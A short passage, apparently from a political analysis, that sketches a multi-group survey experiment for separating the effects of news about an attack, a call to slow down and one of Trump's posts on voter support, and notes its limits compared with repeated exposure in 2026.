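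An experiment could separate the effects of the attack and the call to slow down by dividing people into four groups. One would read about the attack, another about the call, the third about both, and the last about neither. The effect of the call on people who already knew about the attack would be the third group's support minus the first's. A fifth group could read about the attack, the call and one of Trump's posts, to test whether the post reduced trust in the speaker. Participants would still read the messages only once, whereas voters in 2026 saw them repeated for weeks by people they already liked or disliked.
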